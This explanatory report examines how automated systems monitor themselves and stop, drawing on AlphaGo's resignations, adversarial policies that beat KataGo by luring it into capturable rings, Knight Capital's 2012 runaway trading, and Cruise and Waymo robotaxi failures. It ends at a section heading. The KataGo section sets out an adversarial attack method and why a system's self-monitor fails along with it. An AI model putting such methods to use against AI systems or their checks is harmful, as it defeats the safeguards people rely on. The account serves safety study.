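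A thousand games is barely enough to show whether the rate is over the limit. With 940 resignations, chance can move the measured rate by about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be under the limit even though the measured rate is 6%. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round of training. About 2,500 of them would have been played to the end, which narrows the margin to about one point.

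The played-out games probably protect the training too. If the program always resigned in a certain kind of position, every record of such a position would show a loss, and the network would learn that these positions are lost whether or not they are. The same method works for other systems when it is practical to check a random sample of cases regardless of the system's verdict, as in random audits of language models' self-reports.

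The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. In the example, there were 60 games in which neither player would have resigned even at the higher threshold, though each had a loser. That is not a fault in a close game, since the result stays uncertain until late. A more serious limitation is that the program played all these games against a copy of itself, so they can't show how well the threshold works in positions that would arise only against a different opponent.

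### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

Lee had lost the first three games of the 2016 match. In the fourth he played white, and AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. Lee then played move 78, which the commentator Michael Redmond called "really brilliant", and AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

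WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) gives AlphaGo's own estimates of its chance of winning, which Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, had posted on Twitter. The value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only on move 87. Hassabis first wrote that AlphaGo "thought" it was doing well, then explained that he just meant this output. From move 79 to move 86, the estimate gave the program no reason to change course. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, more than ninety moves after the estimate fell.

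A rating of 70% is not absurd, because a well-calibrated program loses three in ten of the games it rates at 70%. The rating may even have been fair before AlphaGo's mistake. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a note from a game-review service, reports that the service's engine, the later program KataGo, would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. If so, AlphaGo started to lose with its reply to that move, and its failure to notice came in the moves after the reply.

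Part of the explanation may be that AlphaGo's search had barely examined Lee's move before he played it. Gigaom reports that the programmers later found AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing there at one in 10,000. The search spends little time on moves it rates as unlikely. But by move 80 the stone was on the board, so the program no longer had to predict it. Either the consequences lay deeper than the search reached, or the training games included too few similar positions for the network to evaluate this one accurately.

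### Making KataGo lose

One lost game is weak evidence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to produce many such failures. They targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary played that copy repeatedly and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that KataGo would answer badly, but it had no access to the network's internal workings. The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary.

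The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Against the patched KataGo, it won all 1,048 games in which KataGo used no search. It also won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one simulation in the search. The paper estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it.

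KataGo's estimates in these games were much less accurate than AlphaGo's had been. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. Wang and colleagues measured the errors by cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability that the program gave to the actual result. A 50% estimate scores 0.69, and 99% confidence in the wrong winner scores 4.6. The average score did not come close to its normal level until 40 to 50 moves before the end of the game.

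No resignation threshold could have dealt with this. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, so a threshold high enough to make it resign would also have made it resign nearly every game it was winning. Playing a tenth of the training games to the end would hardly have helped either, as long as neither player in those games had learned to attack a ring.

### Why the monitor fails along with the player

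These are clear cases of shared error. Suppose a program has ten possible moves that each give it a 50% chance of winning, but its network values one of them at 90%. That mistake causes the program both to play the move and to report a 90% chance of winning. The search steers towards positions that the network rates highly, including those it overrates. An adversary makes this worse by seeking out overrated positions.

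Using separate networks to choose moves and predict the winner may not solve this problem. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had a network for each job, and AlphaGo Zero merged them (DeepMind, 2017). Silver and colleagues found that merging them reduced the error in the predictions and added about 600 Elo points, enough to win roughly 97% of games against the unmerged version. Sharing a network therefore made the monitor more accurate in ordinary play. AlphaGo also lost game 4 with separate networks. Its search still used predictions of the winner to choose moves, so a wrong prediction could still affect both jobs.

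A program can also check itself by searching for longer, which Wang and colleagues describe as a form of self-reflection. This helped somewhat against the adversary. Its win rate against KataGo without the patch fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A longer search is more likely to reach the capture itself, where the danger is obvious, but the same network still evaluates every position on the way there.

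### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

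In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more such positions, and tried two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that it might therefore have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which lacks this built-in emphasis on neighbouring points.

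The first two rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. All the attacks capture rings.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
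| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Blocking any one known attack took few resources, but as of June 2024 Tseng and colleagues had found no defence that withstood a freshly trained adversary.

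They also found an attack that needs no ring. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which KataGo cannot take one back because Go prevents infinite loops by forbidding moves that repeat an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker on each move that the rule forbids, so the failure was not due to a lack of information.

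The transformer result counts against convolution as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining candidate, because playing an opponent that reasons identically may leave whole areas of the game unexplored. If neither player can attack a ring effectively, rings usually survive, and the recorded results make them look safe. The data that should have corrected the shared error then reinforces it.

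### What another observer could see

A person can learn to spot the danger quite easily. One member of Wang's team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the tactic without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

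Human judgement isn't generally better than the program's. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes an early move by AlphaGo in game 5 of the Lee match that looked like a mistake but may have been a creative new idea. AlphaGo won that game. A supervisor who stopped the program whenever it seemed to blunder would have stopped some winning games. People are useful here because they make different mistakes from the program. When an expert and the program disagree, it seems more sensible to look more closely than to let either one overrule the other.

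A second Go program is not a fully independent check, because it can share the first one's weakness. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either, and people have since beaten both with the ring attack. The adversary's own estimates were more informative. They changed more slowly during a game than KataGo's and were less confident, presumably because the adversary had learned from games in which KataGo's rings were captured.

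Even an observer who knew nothing about Go could detect the fault with a short script that compared KataGo's estimates with its results. If its 99% estimates were right, it would lose two such games in a row about once in 10,000 tries, so a second loss would be strong evidence of a fault. The KataGo in these experiments was a frozen copy that carried nothing over from one game to the next, whereas Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop would have recorded the first loss as a violated expectation. Tseng and colleagues suggest a related defence for future work, which would update the program while an attacker is still probing it. Comparing estimates with results works only after the program has lost at least once, which does little harm in Go.

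## Knight Capital: a runaway trading program stopped by hand

The first sign of a fault in a trading program may be a loss large enough to ruin the firm. On 1 August 2012 an automated program at Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, began buying and selling far more shares than its customers had ordered. The trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

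### How the program lost count

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, was a router, a program that sends orders to exchanges at high speed. SMARS received a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought or sold the number of shares specified in the parent order.

An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, kept a running count of those shares. If a parent order for 1,000 shares was split into child orders of 100, for example, the count would reach 1,000 after ten child orders and Power Peg would stop. The count was an unusually good measure of progress because it measured the goal itself.

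Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function earlier in SMARS's sequence of operations and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer had a count to make it stop. The fault stayed hidden for seven years because Knight was not using the code.

In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to open a new trading programme for small investors, and Knight wrote code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new function instead. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

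On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second.

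Another part of Knight's order-handling system correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS as the losses mounted. This fault is easier to fix than KataGo's, whose estimate of its own position was wrong. The SEC suggests a control that compares the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that entered it. A rule against trading more shares than the customer ordered could have blocked the first surplus order, and it can be written without predicting the market or knowing that Power Peg exists.

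### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss built up at a constant rate, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

| SMARS stopped after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $256 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | none |

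The losses probably did not build up at a constant rate, because Knight's staff accidentally spread the fault to the other seven servers during the morning. The SEC does not say when this happened. If it happened halfway through, and each server handled an equal share of the affected orders, the loss would have built up eight times as fast in the second half as in the first. The first half would account for a ninth of the total, or $51 million, and a stop after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $11 million. In that case, the table understates how much a quick stop would have saved.

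The $460 million is Knight's total loss on the positions, including whatever it lost in closing them after SMARS had stopped. The figure per minute is therefore what letting SMARS run for another minute eventually cost, and nobody watching at the time could have seen it on a screen.

### What the people outside could see

The first warnings came at 8:01 in the morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had also received some flagged orders for trading before the opening. As SMARS processed them, an internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, understandably, since people who receive dozens of automatic messages learn to skip them. But the emails named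 the function that was about to cause the trouble, and nobody used them to diagnose it after the opening either.

Senior staff noticed something was wrong when the market opened. They saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which included shares that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. They could not quickly tell where these positions came from, because the account collected positions from several sources.

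Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had taken place, could not block an order, and raised no alarms. It did not display the limits on the accounts, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning.

The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion by the end. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. If the loss was proportional to the position, a block at that point would have kept the loss to about $140,000. Even an automatic limit of $200 million would have stopped SMARS after 81 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million.

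Knight had a price control that kept child orders within 9.5% of the best market price at the time SMARS received the parent order. But it did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would not have counted the shares traded.

Knight had no procedure for this kind of emergency, so its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This must have seemed sensible, since the trouble had begun on the first day of the new programme. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

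The team would have done better to disconnect SMARS first and look for the cause afterwards. A needless stop would also have cost money, because SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and most of its orders were presumably genuine. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a needless stop would have cost Knight $1 million a minute. The real fault cost $10.2 million a minute, so stopping would have had the lower expected cost if the chance of a fault was above about 9%. Staff who saw billions of dollars of unexplained positions could have been far surer than that. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do about a failure they had already seen.

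### Whether an automatic limit would have been enough

The timings suggest that a simple limit outside SMARS would have saved Knight. Such a limit is like a timeout that measures money instead of time. It would have needed no information about Power Peg, the flag or the missed server, and would also have worked against faults nobody had thought of.

Knight had already had a smaller accident that showed the value of this. In October 2011 it ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday one of its desks was still using the test data to generate price quotes. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, it restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. It did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. For a broker, a limit on the firm's total exposure is the equivalent of the expectation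 of forward progress that Anderson and colleagues proposed for driverless vehicles.

The designer still has to decide what the limit should count. Knight's 4 million trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would have let them all through. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. A cap on the difference between purchases and sales would have helped little more, because that difference was only about $350 million, so the limit has to count the total of about $6.65 billion.

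A limit also has to leave room for ordinary business. A firm-wide limit at a firm as large as Knight would have to be much higher than the $2 million limit on one account, so SMARS would have run for longer before reaching it. If the limit is too low, it blocks genuine orders, and staff may respond by raising it.

On a second reading of the case, the stop matters less, because Knight still had all the positions when SMARS stopped. A limit that blocks new orders cannot reverse trades that have already taken place. The firm had to sell $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and buy back the $3.15 billion it had sold short. Selling quickly pushes prices down, while selling slowly leaves the firm exposed to price changes in the meantime.

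Knight's own trading had made this worse. In 75 of the stocks, it accounted for more than 20% of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half, and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight had bought at prices that its own buying had pushed up, and they could fall back once it stopped. The final loss was about 7% of the total position, roughly what one would expect if many of these moves reversed.

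The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days and that Getco, a rival trading firm, helped bail it out along with others. Knight and Getco merged the following year.

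This second reading is correct about what happened, but it strengthens the case for a fast limit. A large broker could have sold the positions left after one second without trouble, while those left after 45 minutes nearly ruined Knight. Letting SMARS run longer would not have helped at any point. A fast limit is harder to defend in some other systems, where stopping itself does harm. An outside limit would have saved Knight but left it some surplus shares to sell, whereas the count that Power Peg had lost would have prevented any surplus.

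### What the market access rule requires

The law already required most of what Knight lacked. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with its first requirements from July 2011. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue outside the exchanges), and those that give their customers such access.

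A firm's controls must stop an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block mistaken orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period. The firm must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The firm sets the limits itself, but the rule requires the controls to be "reasonably designed".

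Knight's own reviewers had concluded that it complied with the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and did not notice that this fell short of certifying that it complied. Knight paid $12 million, the amount it had lost on average every 70 seconds during the malfunction, to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

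The rule was still in force in 2026, and firms still found it hard to follow. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, lists current failings. Some firms set unreasonable limits, or raised them during the day without proper approval or a way to ensure they came down again. Some exempted certain order types from their price controls, and others relied on several separate controls without looking at the total.

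FINRA also reports that better firms use "hard" blocks for some orders, which no one can override. With a "soft" block, a member of staff can release the order but must record the reason, which a supervisor reviews separately. Some firms also compare the prices of successive child orders with the market price when the first one was sent, to see whether a long series of small orders is moving the market. FINRA recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger, and Power Peg's counter would have benefited from a similar test in 2005.

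### How exchange kill switches work

An exchange can also stop a firm's orders as they arrive. The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change to Amend its Rules to Add New Rule 7.19* (2020) describes how this works at the NYSE. A firm can set a maximum value or number of shares for any single order, and the exchange rejects an order that exceeds it. The firm can also set a daily limit on its total trading. This limit counts both purchases and sales as positive amounts, so they don't cancel out as they largely did in Knight's positions.

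The firm chooses in advance what happens if it exceeds the daily limit. The exchange can just notify the firm, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel those still waiting to trade, except auction-only orders. A block lasts until the firm agrees to resume.

The *kill switch* is a separate function that cancels the firm's waiting orders or blocks new ones, but only when somebody at the firm tells the exchange to use it. Knight's staff would still have had to make that decision, and their delay was in deciding. A notification would have added little to what they had already seen in the 33 Account. Of the choices at the NYSE, the automatic block fits the events of 1 August best, although none of them reverses a completed trade.

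A broker can let its clearing firm, which settles its trades, also set limits and use the kill switch. If the two set different limits, the exchange applies the stricter one. The clearing firm bears the loss if the broker cannot pay, so it has a reason to stop the broker even when the broker's staff want to keep looking for the fault.

Exchanges have since refined these controls. The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 7.19* (2024) lets firms set separate daily limits for waiting orders and completed trades. According to FX News Group's *Cboe Options Exchanges introduce optional risk limit control enhancements*, Cboe's US options exchanges offer a setting from April 2026 that makes the computer that detects a breach act on it immediately.

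All of these controls are optional. The SEC's *Proposed Rule Change to Amend Commentary .03 to Rule 7.19* (2026), which gives NYSE floor brokers wider use of them, repeats that they supplement a firm's own controls and do not by themselves satisfy the market access rule. One practical reason is that the NYSE's limits cover only trading on the NYSE. A firm that sets a limit of $100 million at each of ten exchanges can trade $1 billion before all ten have blocked it, and only the firm can add up the total as it grows.

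## Robotaxis: when stopping is itself an action

A kill switch suits a trading firm because a broker can usually stop sending orders for an hour and lose only some business. A stopped car still takes up road that other people need, and it may be somewhere dangerous, so whoever stops it also decides where it stands. Driverless taxis in San Francisco have failed in opposite ways. In October 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. During a power cut in December 2025, taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stood still at junctions they should have crossed.

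### Where a car can safely stop

Engineers call the state that a self-driving car should reach after a fault a *minimal risk condition*, which is the road version of a safe state. How low the risk can go depends on what still works. A filing by Cruise (2024) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, includes the company's own scale of faults:

| State | Fault | What the car does |
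|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs servicing | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main self-driving function | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
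| 5 | Total loss of the main self-driving function | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse the fault, the fewer options the car has for where to stop. A car in state 5 may stop in the middle of a junction, but if it has lost its main driving software, trying to reach the kerb would probably do more harm.

Whether a robotaxi should stop depends as much on its surroundings as on the fault, and a simple timeout takes no account of those surroundings. In a traffic lane, a stationary car may be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance. Stopping on a railway crossing is especially dangerous, because a train cannot steer around the car and may be unable to brake in time. A car with a doubtful sensor should therefore stop before the rails, but if it is already on them, it should keep going. If there is a person under the car, it should stop at once and stay there, even in a busy junction.

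### The Cruise collision

The filing contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise dealt with its regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. This is a reason for caution about the report's account of Cruise's conduct. Exponent also worked for Cruise and relied on the company's data, but it could check the sequence of events against video and sensor recordings.

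At about 9:29 in the evening, a woman crossed 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the path of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. Exponent timed what followed from the moment when the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
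| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer away |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 | Its traction control responds to resistance under the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

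The first impact was hard to avoid. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and the car had to start braking by that moment to miss her. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Earlier, the software had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either path would cross the car's, and did not account for what might happen if the two collided.

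The second movement was avoidable. The collision detection system correctly registered an impact, then used data on the objects the car had been tracking just before to work out which part of the car had been hit. By then the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her at the side of the car, and the system recorded a side impact.

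The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact like this one, to pull over in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. It was already in that lane, so it should have stayed where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not register its position as a valid place to stop. The car set off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping.

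The software's uncertainty about what it had hit made no difference, because after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a pedestrian. The rules therefore allowed the car to drive on after a side impact with what the software classed as a person. In terms of Anderson and Perlis's metacognitive loop, the system noted the anomaly, assessed it wrongly, and then responded as designed. Better information was available from one of the left-hand cameras, which showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

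A much cruder check, based on wheel speed, stopped the car. The left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and once the difference had built up far enough, the car entered a degraded state that ended the movement. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the system flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, when in fact the wheel was spinning on the woman's leg. The car could otherwise have moved as much as 100 feet. The check worked despite the wrong diagnosis because it did not depend on the tracking data that had caused the collision detector's error.

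Even an alert remote operator with a stop button would have had trouble stopping the car in time. Luu records that the car sent a three-second video of the collision to Cruise's remote assistance centre at 9:29. The next morning Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car had moved one or two car lengths before the remote staff were connected. The whole movement took seven seconds, too little time to count on someone seeing the video, understanding it and pressing the button. Knight Capital's staff, by comparison, had 45 minutes. The protection had to be in the car already, for example as a rule that it stays put after hitting a person until someone has looked.

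The drawback of such a rule is that a car that has only clipped a traffic cone will block a lane. Suppose that dragging a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives (an invented figure, and perhaps a low one). Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below about one in a thousand. The software could hardly have been that sure nobody was there after hitting something at nearly 19 mph and losing track of it. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

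California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October over the company's disclosure as well as the accident, and Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems on 2 November. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October. Cruise tried to show a full video at those meetings but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

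### The Waymo power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before it crosses. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its driverless service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

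The car waits at the junction until somebody answers. This is sensible for a single car, since a junction without lights is risky and a human opinion takes a few seconds. Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and directed the cars to park or return to their depots.

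Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure, but both figures seem to be the number of stops rather than cars.

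Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage counts a three-minute stop the same as an hour-long one, so it doesn't show how long the cars blocked traffic. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reports about driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one blocked vehicle was 41 minutes late. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. The agency thinks its count is far too low, because staff in an emergency have more urgent work than filling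 in reports, but it admits that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Slow answers to confirmation checks do not explain all of the trouble, because at least one incident happened long before the surge in requests. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, a Waymo car was in the way, and they had to spend time moving it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That fits the timing, as Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after the surge began. But the software made the cars wait at the junction for an answer, which was safe only as long as answers came quickly.

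### Why the help ran out

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose a company has 900 cars and 20 remote staff, each of whom clears one request a minute. On a normal day each car makes one request an hour, or 15 a minute for the whole fleet, and the staff keep up easily. In a power cut each car makes a request after every 15 minutes of driving, or 60 a minute for the fleet. The staff still clear only 20 a minute, so the backlog grows by 40 every minute. At that rate, 400 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them would wait another 20 minutes for an answer.

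The growth slows because a waiting car makes no new requests. Allowing for this, about 290 cars are waiting after ten minutes. The backlog levels off when 600 cars are waiting and 300 are driving, because 300 driving cars make 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can clear. From then on, a typical car drives for 15 minutes and waits for 30. Two-thirds of the fleet is blocking the road at any moment, even though the staff are working at full capacity and no car has a fault.

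Even after the lights come back and each car returns to one request an hour, the staff need about 66 minutes to clear the 600 waiting cars. A similar delay may help explain why San Francisco received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The cars had stopped taking passengers, but they still had to cross dark junctions to return to base.

Waymo's real figures are less complete. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026, and KQED reports a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one member of staff for every 43 cars. If Waymo had the same number on duty in December and each request took a minute, the 829 cars in the affected area could have occupied all 70 staff by each making one request every 12 minutes. The requests came in a concentrated spike, so the average load would not have given much warning.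 Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and even if every crossing had led to a request, the average would have been only about 11 a minute between noon and 11 pm.

Staffing plans for a remote centre work well when cars need help independently of one another, because the requests then spread out over time. A power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once and for the same reason. Tripling the staff in the example would just about cover the surge, but 45 of the 60 people would have nothing to do on a normal day. It is cheaper to notice that the requests have a common cause and answer them together.

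Some robotaxis were also blocking others in images from that Saturday, Smith wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Even if a staff member gives the right answer to a car at the back of the queue, it can't move until the car at the front does.

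The same surge also weakened the backup, Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which city staff can phone when a car is in the way. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it between about 3 and 8 pm, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars. The cars' way of asking for help and the city's way of reporting a stuck car therefore failed at the same time. In June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

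### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, and that staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there make fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region would not need to contact remote staff about dead lights at all.

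The alert measures progress across the whole fleet. No single car could have detected the problem from its own state, because a car waiting for an answer was working as designed. The useful signal was the number of cars sending the same query, which only the company could see.

The second change removes a human check, so it matters how good the cars are without one. KQED reports Waymo's claim that its cars crossed 7,000 dark junctions without incident. If those crossings were independent and equally risky, that record would imply, with 95% confidence, an incident rate below about one in 2,300. But remote staff had confirmed an unknown share of the crossings, presumably including the hardest ones, so the record is weaker evidence of how often the cars would be right alone. The next emergency may also be harder than the power cut. After an earthquake, for example, a junction may have worse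 problems than a dark traffic light.

City officials wanted more than software updates, and asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's fleet and joint exercises to test them. The fire and emergency departments also wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" messages directly, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the March hearing. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human within 30 seconds. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that remote assistance itself needs regulation.

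### Two ways to write the duty to stop

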